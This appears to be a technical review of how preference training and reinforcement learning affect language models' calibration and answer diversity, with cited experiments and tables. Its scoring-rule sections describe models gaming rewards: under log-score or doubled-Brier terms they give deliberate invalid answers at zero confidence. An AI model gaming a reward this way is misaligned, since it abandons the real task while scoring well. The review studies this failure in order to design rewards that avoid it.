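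Longer DPO training can worsen calibration even when accuracy doesn't fall. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The likely cause is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. A version that capped the gap held accuracy at 47.6%, but its ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. None of these experiments isolates the effect of PPO.

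### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. After training, developers choose the temperature that minimizes log loss on questions with known answers. Because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the options, accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays the same.

If a model answers two-option questions with 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, its log odds are 2.94 and should be 0.85. Dividing them by a temperature of T = 3.5 corrects the gap. In another subject, the model might be right 85% of the time at the same confidence. The correct temperature there is 1.7, so T = 3.5 would make the model underconfident.

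Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this problem on four models trained with DPO or RLHF. They tested each on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives the ECE:

| Model | No scaling | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
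| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions left a small calibration error in all four models, but one fitted on Alpaca made two of them worse calibrated than they were without scaling. Jin and colleagues propose further fine-tuning that raises entropy while keeping the training loss low. On the same test, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

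A single temperature also can't restore information that the probabilities no longer contain. If a right answer and a wrong one both have a confidence of 99%, scaling lowers both by the same amount. With two options, such as "yes" and "no", scaling never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, SFT raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, which rescaling "yes" and "no" could not have done.

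One experiment tested the practical difference with a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to zero or one. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%. Temperature scaling could also spread the values out, but at similar search rates of about 20%, each search improved accuracy more after SFT because the model's confidence better predicted which questions it would get wrong.

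## What does training do to the confidence a model states?

Chat model users usually can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. A model might answer "Sydney" with a probability of 60% and then write "100% sure" nearly every time. The answer and the percentage come from different next-token distributions, and training can change one without changing the other.

A model's stated confidence can be a better or worse guide to whether its answer is right than its token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their probabilities. In the paper's own experiments, a model trained with RLVR on factual questions showed the opposite. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling right answers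 from wrong ones, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing earns more than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen threshold. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess with a 60% chance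 of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than abstaining.

The right-or-wrong reward is also the same whether a given answer is followed by "60% sure" or "100% sure". The objective therefore doesn't determine the stated confidence, and any change in it is a side effect of other updates.

### Reward models score confident wording higher

In RLHF, the reward can depend on the confidence a model states, and it tends to push that confidence up. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even for rejected answers. The implicit reward of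 Tülu 2, a model trained with DPO, had the same bias.

A small β magnifies this bias, as it does any other difference in reward. At β = 0.02, a reward bonus of 0.2 for writing "9" instead of "3" multiplies the odds of "9" over "3" by about 22,000 at the optimum.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the SFT models' confidence scores varied widely, while the models trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

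How much of the bias PPO passes on seems to depend on whether the training prompts ask for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary prompts, and again after adding a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) when the models answered without reasoning first, with accuracy in brackets:

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
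|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (71.8%) | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.222 (77.5%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 (41.1%) | 0.425 (46.5%) | 0.548 (44.1%) |
| Professional subjects from MMLU | 0.431 (48.0%) | 0.408 (50.5%) | 0.495 (50.1%) |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). Estimated this way, average confidence on the three tests was 87% to 93% after SFT, 89% to 94% after ordinary PPO, and 99% to 100% after PPO with confidence requests.

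Ordinary PPO lowered Llama-3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose, although the paper reports that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. With confidence requests, ECE rose in nine of the twelve. For Mistral-7B answering without reasoning, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer, then adjusts the reward:

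r = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − average r̂) (s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the reward for the answer alone and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. On CommonsenseQA, the first remedy reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.121 and the second reduced it to 0.046, with little change in accuracy. But AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so the models' confidence was lower without being much more informative.

The second remedy's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy states full confidence when its expected reward is above average and zero confidence otherwise. The remedy therefore doesn't encourage a model to state its actual chance of being right.

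### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues use a reward that does encourage accurate confidence. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence:

R = z − (q − z)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, this term averages

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Subtracting it from p gives an average reward of

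p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. That maximum is p², so the best policy also chooses the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

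However, the incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the average reward, compared with 0.05 under the right-or-wrong reward.

To test the idea, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with and without the Brier term and with no KL penalty. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the models on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar datasets, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science:

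| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE, but only because accuracy rose. The trained model's ECE equals its error rate on both sets of tests, as we would expect if it always stated about 100% confidence. The base model's average confidence was already about 93%. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

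The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When told to skip the analysis, it had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar datasets, still far lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. When the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was asked to write such an analysis, its ECE was 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the unfamiliar datasets. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, though asking for the analysis does remove the increase in ECE on unfamiliar tasks.

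That increase was small or absent in other models too. On the unfamiliar datasets, the right-or-wrong reward left ECE at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and changed it from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The Brier term reduced ECE to 0.20 for OLMo and 0.17 for Qwen. So the benefit of the Brier term is better established than the harm from ordinary RLVR.

The Brier term doesn't help on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, both trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B were right about 91% of the time, so a model that always claimed near-certainty would look well calibrated. ECE was 0.09 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.30 with the Brier term, probably because the second model was underconfident.

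Damani and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly matching the Brier term, and 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets. But this approach requires training and running a second large model.

### Which scoring rules can reward a wrong answer?

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to a right-or-wrong reward can make a deliberately wrong answer pay. The reward is then 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating the true probability earns

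p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues showed this with a small guessing game. Five options had unknown probabilities, and the model saw up to five draws before predicting the next one. With the Brier term, Qwen2.5-7B was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic term, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. But training with the logarithmic term didn't collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

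Tan and colleagues found the same failure on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards, including one that doubles the weight of the Brier term. With double weight, the average reward for stating the true probability is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The table gives accuracy:

| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
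|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| With Brier term | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| With doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| With logarithmic term | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

On the HotpotQA variant, the doubled Brier term caused a relative drop in accuracy of 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that the model should give up when it is unlikely to succeed. Accuracy collapsed completely on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, but changed little on BigMath. The formula shows when giving up earns a higher reward, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training.

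Multiplying the logarithmic term by about 0.19 avoided the problem, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the right-or-wrong reward. With this weight, giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

Developers can also choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. With the Brier term, overstating or understating a 60% chance by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues tested another reward that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With this reward, overstating the chance by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.08, while understating it by 20 points lowers it by 0.04. As expected, rewards of this kind tended to produce less overconfident models. This reward is never positive for a wrong answer, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%,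 so a sound incentive doesn't guarantee successful training.

### Confidence values that the model rarely writes

A reward can correct a model's stated confidence only if the policy sometimes samples a better one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to state their confidence in their answers to mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their stated confidence was concentrated at high values even when the answers were wrong.

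The policy gradient on a confidence value is proportional to the probability of sampling it, as with any token. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 samples and 20% in the other. Under the Brier term, the average push towards "20%" is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often. A group of 32 samples has a 72% chance of containing no "20%".

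Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and found that the model's stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 40% of the samples are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers but learns the confidence from both right and wrong ones.

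The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier term only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
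| CalibSFT, then Brier term | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the Brier term alone lowers ECE without helping the model separate right answers from wrong ones, because AUROC did not rise during their training run. Their final results don't support so strong a claim, since AUROC was higher than the untrained model's on both sets of benchmarks. Starting from CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. SFT alone lowered AUROC on the general benchmarks, so SFT and reinforcement learning seem to complement each other.

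### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Confidence stated before reasoning can reflect only how often the model solves questions like this one, so its training target is the success rate of the group of sampled answers. Confidence stated afterwards can also reflect the particular solution, so its target is whether the model's own answer is right.

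The group target is the same for every answer to a question, so if the model also states the same initial confidence each time, this part of the reward is identical across the group and contributes nothing to GRPO's advantages. In early runs, the stated initial confidence collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the initial confidence alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

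On mathematics problems like those in training, the final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.092 for the Brier term with a single confidence figure. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the difference was small (0.022 compared with 0.029). On trivia questions, the method reduced ECE from 0.161 to 0.082 for the smaller model and from 0.144 to 0.111 for the larger one.

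When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes. The choice of target probably matters more for the final confidence, which the model states after reasoning. For confidence stated before reasoning, both targets have the same average on a given question, so using the group's success rate mainly reduces noise. After reasoning, the group's success rate sets the same target for right and wrong answers to the same question.

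In these experiments, ordinary RLVR, with its right-or-wrong reward, left ECE on the mathematics problems nearly unchanged for the smaller model (0.208 to 0.211) and raised it for the larger (0.137 to 0.162). On the unfamiliar datasets it raised ECE in all six comparisons, for example from 0.248 to 0.400 for the larger model on graduate-level science questions, even though accuracy improved.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

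Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 0.042, although their accuracies were almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%).

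At least six of the 36 comparisons are doubtful because the published figures for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model. The doubtful figures also rule out the cleanest test, which would have compared the same Qwen3 weights with and without long reasoning.

Other experiments support the view that the reasoning itself helps. Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and retracted steps from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the discussion of confidence raised ECE to 0.063. They also added three examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompts of ordinary models. GLM-4-32B's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without training.

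These results don't show that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards improves stated confidence. Yoon et al. compared finished models, which differ in much more than one training stage, and R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Damani et al. and Finlay et al. changed the reward and kept the starting model fixed, so their experiments are better evidence of training's effect.

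The findings are compatible if long reasoning produces evidence about whether an answer is right, but a right-or-wrong reward gives the model no incentive to reflect that evidence in its stated confidence. The studies also differed in how much their models reasoned. Damani and colleagues' model trained on the right-or-wrong reward wrote an average of only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. However, when Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve, and even the better-calibrated models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

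## Can training keep several good answers likely?

Adding a Brier term to the reward can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Developers can also change the reward to keep several good answers likely. Other methods change the divergence that training minimizes, the constraint on the policy, the preference data or the way users sample answers. Most tests so far use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models tested have 32 billion.

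### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Under a KL penalty, two answers are equally likely at the optimum when the gap in their rewards exactly offsets the gap in their log reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Developers set a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

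r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(y)]

and answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the tilted distribution, the weight of a good answer becomes ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) = ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for all of them.

In the earlier four-answer example, answers B and D are both right, with reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and β is 0.5. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while D's reward rises to 1 + 0.5 log 6 = 1.90, which gives both answers a weight of 2.2. With the same adjustment for C, the optimal policy gives each right answer a probability of 0.31 and the wrong one 0.07. Without the adjustment, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09, and the wrong answer has 0.12.

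In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with a random 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a reward model:

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct word sequences | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
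| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved output quality and variety of wording, but embedding diversity stayed below the untrained model's. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's lead is unlikely to be noise. In a test on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-reward molecules than the usual method.

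MARA's target is uniform over texts, not over ideas. If one good idea has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the target gives the first idea 99% of their combined probability.

### Dividing the reward by probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. A common outcome no longer gains more just because the policy samples it more often. Averaged over samples, the logit of outcome i changes in proportion to

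r(i) − p(i) Σⱼ r(j)

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Suppose two outcomes both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their scaled rewards are 1.11 and 10, and their logits change by −0.8 and +0.8 times the step size, so the policy moves towards an even split. The average update is the same as for minimizing the forward KL from a target proportional to reward.

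In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. This works only if outcomes repeat. If all 16 answers in a group are different texts and each counts as its own outcome, scaling multiplies every reward by the same number and has no effect after normalization. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, scaling doesn't preserve different ways of reaching it. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, the policy trained with GRPO eventually went almost only to the first. With scaling, the policy continued to reach both destinations but settled on a few paths to each.

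The largest gains came on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid hypotheses. With scaling, the model recovered 44% of the valid hypotheses for causal graphs (up from 16%), 90% for three-dimensional shapes (up from 32%), and 61% for Boolean rules (up from 10%). The 44% for causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability floor, and the worst combination gave 18%.

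The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task, scaling raised the number of high-reward molecules from the baseline's 1 to 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same baseline method found 5,433 on that task, though probably with more evaluations. Much of the apparent gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

### Forward-KL penalties

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with divergences that penalize a policy for losing what the starting model could do. Before training, the starting model answers each question eight times to separate the questions it has nearly mastered from the harder ones. On the harder questions, training uses GRPO's clipped objective with no divergence penalty. On the nearly mastered ones, it minimizes only the divergence from the starting model. With the forward KL, this amounts to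 SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. A second version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. Bird resembles the training data and Spider is a different benchmark. The greedy score comes from always choosing the most likely token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
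|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon, all questions in both sets | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird, but forward KL did better on Spider. Only the last version beat the starting model's pass@16 on Bird, and its greedy score was lower than GRPO's. The method also removes the penalty from harder questions, so its gains may not all come from the choice of divergence.

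In mathematics, the Jensen-Shannon version raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@k from 65.4% to 70.7%, while GRPO raised it to 67.7%. Both methods lowered Llama's average, from 55.1% to 54.2% with the Jensen-Shannon version and to 51.8% with GRPO. The forward-KL version also prevented forgetting. After training on database queries, its average score on mathematics was 61.0%, compared with 60.4% before training and 52.4% with GRPO.

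A forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee that every good answer stays likely. Suppose the reference model makes two answers equally likely, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. At the optimum, the second answer has a probability of about 5% with a forward-KL penalty and 0.005% with a reverse-KL penalty. If β is 0.001, its probability is only 0.5% even with the forward-KL penalty. When the rewards are equal, the forward-KL penalty only keeps the reference model's proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of a reward with a forward-KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the textbook description of forward KL as mass-covering doesn't apply here. *SAGE* (2026) warns that weakening or replacing the usual penalty often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

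### Matching an explicit target

A forward KL can also serve as the training loss instead of as a penalty on reward. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take as their target p*, the reference model with its wrong answers removed. They train the policy to match it using α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. Each sampled answer earns

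(p*(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. Suppose the target for three right answers is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the policy gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At α = 0.25 they earn −0.26, 1.47 and 4.62, so the neglected answers get the strongest push. At α = 0.999 all three earn almost exactly 0 and wrong answers earn −1, which is nearly the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, using 200 test problems. GRPO scored far above the untrained model at pass@1 but had fallen below it by pass@16. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method and stayed ahead of the untrained model, but its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's. At α = 0.999, pass@1 matched GRPO's.

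GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.1 also preserved coverage well, so the experiment doesn't show that the forward KL is necessary. In both that run and the one with α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. Without the cap on rewards, training was unstable when α was 0.5 or less.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reverse KL but trains a small extra network to estimate the normalizing constant Z. The policy then minimizes a squared error that would be zero at the tilted distribution if the method didn't also divide log probabilities by answer length. With that division and the published reward weight of 15, zero error in a group of half right and half wrong answers would require the right and wrong answers' log ratios to the reference model to differ by 30 per token. Training can't get close to that, so FlowRL's results don't come from matching its stated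 target.

FlowRL raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 32.5% to 35.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 38.3% to 48.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini also rated FlowRL's solutions as much more varied. On a coding benchmark, though, pass@16 rose by 4.0 points and single-answer accuracy by 4.7, so there is little sign that FlowRL improved coverage beyond the gain in accuracy. On HypoSpace, it recovered fewer valid hypotheses than GRPO in two of three domains.

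*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO). For each group of sampled answers, DMPO applies one softmax to the rewards to get target probabilities and another to the answers' average log probabilities per token. It then adds the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities to GRPO's loss. Answers with equal rewards get equal targets. However, averaging per token makes a collapse look much smaller than it is. If two answers of 100 tokens have average log probabilities of −0.2 and −0.6, DMPO's measure puts them at 60% and 40%, although the first is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the second.

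On hard optimization problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems included images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 38.4%. These gains suggest better exploration, but the measure doesn't count how many different good solutions the model can produce.

### Constraining only the right answers

An ordinary KL penalty increases when a policy becomes more accurate as well as when it loses variety. In the four-answer example, the penalty for p* is 0.69 even though p* keeps the right answers in their original proportions. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model only among right answers. This penalty is 0 for p* and 0.51 for a policy that always answers B.

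To apply the penalty, training computes log [π(y)/ref(y)] for each right answer in a group and subtracts the average over the right answers. If two right answers have log ratios of 2.0 and 0.5, the first answer's reward falls by 0.75β and the second's rises by 0.75β. The penalty's expected strength is proportional to the number of right answers minus one, so it has no effect in a group with a single right answer. Keeping answers varied on the hardest questions therefore depends on updates from easier ones.

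The restoring force matters because sampling noise alone can narrow a policy. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly training a model on its own samples with the same reward for every answer lowers expected entropy. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics for 20 epochs, a conditional penalty with weight 1 kept right answers about as varied as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3 did, with consistently higher accuracy. Models trained without a penalty were more accurate on problems like the training data but collapsed on much harder ones.

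In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual problem by maximizing entropy among policies whose average reward is at least as high as the RLHF policy's. The resulting policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the text's reward and λ is a constant set by the minimum average reward. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so two texts with the same reward are equally likely, even if one is gibberish that the reward model overrates.

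A second version adds a limit on the KL divergence, so the trained model's output distribution again depends on the reference model's probabilities, now raised to a power below 1. With the published settings the exponent is 0.71, so an answer that was 6 times as likely as another equally good one becomes 3.6 times as likely. In tests on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both versions gave more varied answers than RLHF to the chat questions in MT-Bench. Pan and colleagues report no loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4o.

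### Preference training with separate weights

The KL penalty combines two terms, since KL(π ‖ ref) equals minus the policy's entropy minus the average of log ref(y) over its answers. Slocum and colleagues (2025) give these terms separate weights in preference training. With a weight κ on entropy and β on closeness to the reference model, the optimum is

p(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/κ) exp(r(y)/κ)

When κ equals β, this is the usual tilted distribution. A larger κ flattens it, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers from that distribution at temperature κ/β. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, raising κ from 0.5 to 1 increases D's probability from 0.09 to 0.16, but it also increases the wrong answer's probability from 0.12 to 0.18.

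Pan and colleagues found that this method usually gave more variety than RLHF but was unstable. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave the least variety of any method they tested, and on both Llama models its quality was lower than the untrained model's. But their own version with a KL limit has an optimum of the same form, so part of the difference in results may come from the choice of weights.

Developers can instead change which pairs the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) samples several answers to a prompt, then trains the model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer over a common, low-quality one. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer should then cause less squeezing, because that answer is already likely. The method needs a reliable quality threshold, because if the threshold is too low, the model would learn to prefer answers that are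 unusual but not good.

### Temperature and verbalized sampling

Users can raise the temperature without retraining the model, but temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose an answer needs 200 tokens and, at a temperature of 1, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 each time, with one wrong alternative. The whole answer is right 13% of the time. At a temperature of 2, each right token's probability falls to 0.91, and the whole answer is right about 5 times in a billion.

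Changing the sampling settings didn't restore lost variety in experiments either. Raising the temperature only slightly improved pass@k for Yue and colleagues' trained model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected answers that resembled one another even at a temperature of 1.0, so cautious settings can't explain the similarity.

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. The user asks for, say, five stories with a probability for each, and the model writes them all in one reply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed the method along with their account of typicality bias, and report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. This suggests that a post-trained model can still produce some variety when prompted differently. But each item in the list depends on those before it, so agreement among the items is not evidence that an answer is right. The stated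 probabilities also may not match how often the model would produce each story.

### When is variety only error?

The remedies pursue different kinds of variety. Suppose three good answers have equal rewards and the reference model produces them in the ratio 6:3:1. The table shows the ratio each method aims for:

| Method | Target ratio |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or forward-KL penalty | 6 : 3 : 1 |
| α-divergence to p*, conditional KL | 6 : 3 : 1 |
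| Entropy maximization with a KL limit (exponent 0.71) | 3.6 : 2.2 : 1 |
| MARA, inverse probability scaling, entropy maximization without a KL limit | 1 : 1 : 1 |

Splitting probability evenly among good answers suits a search for new molecules or proofs, where a checker can discard failures and the rarest success may be the most useful. A simulated survey should instead reproduce how often people hold each view. When a factual question has one right answer, only the wording and the reasoning can usefully vary.

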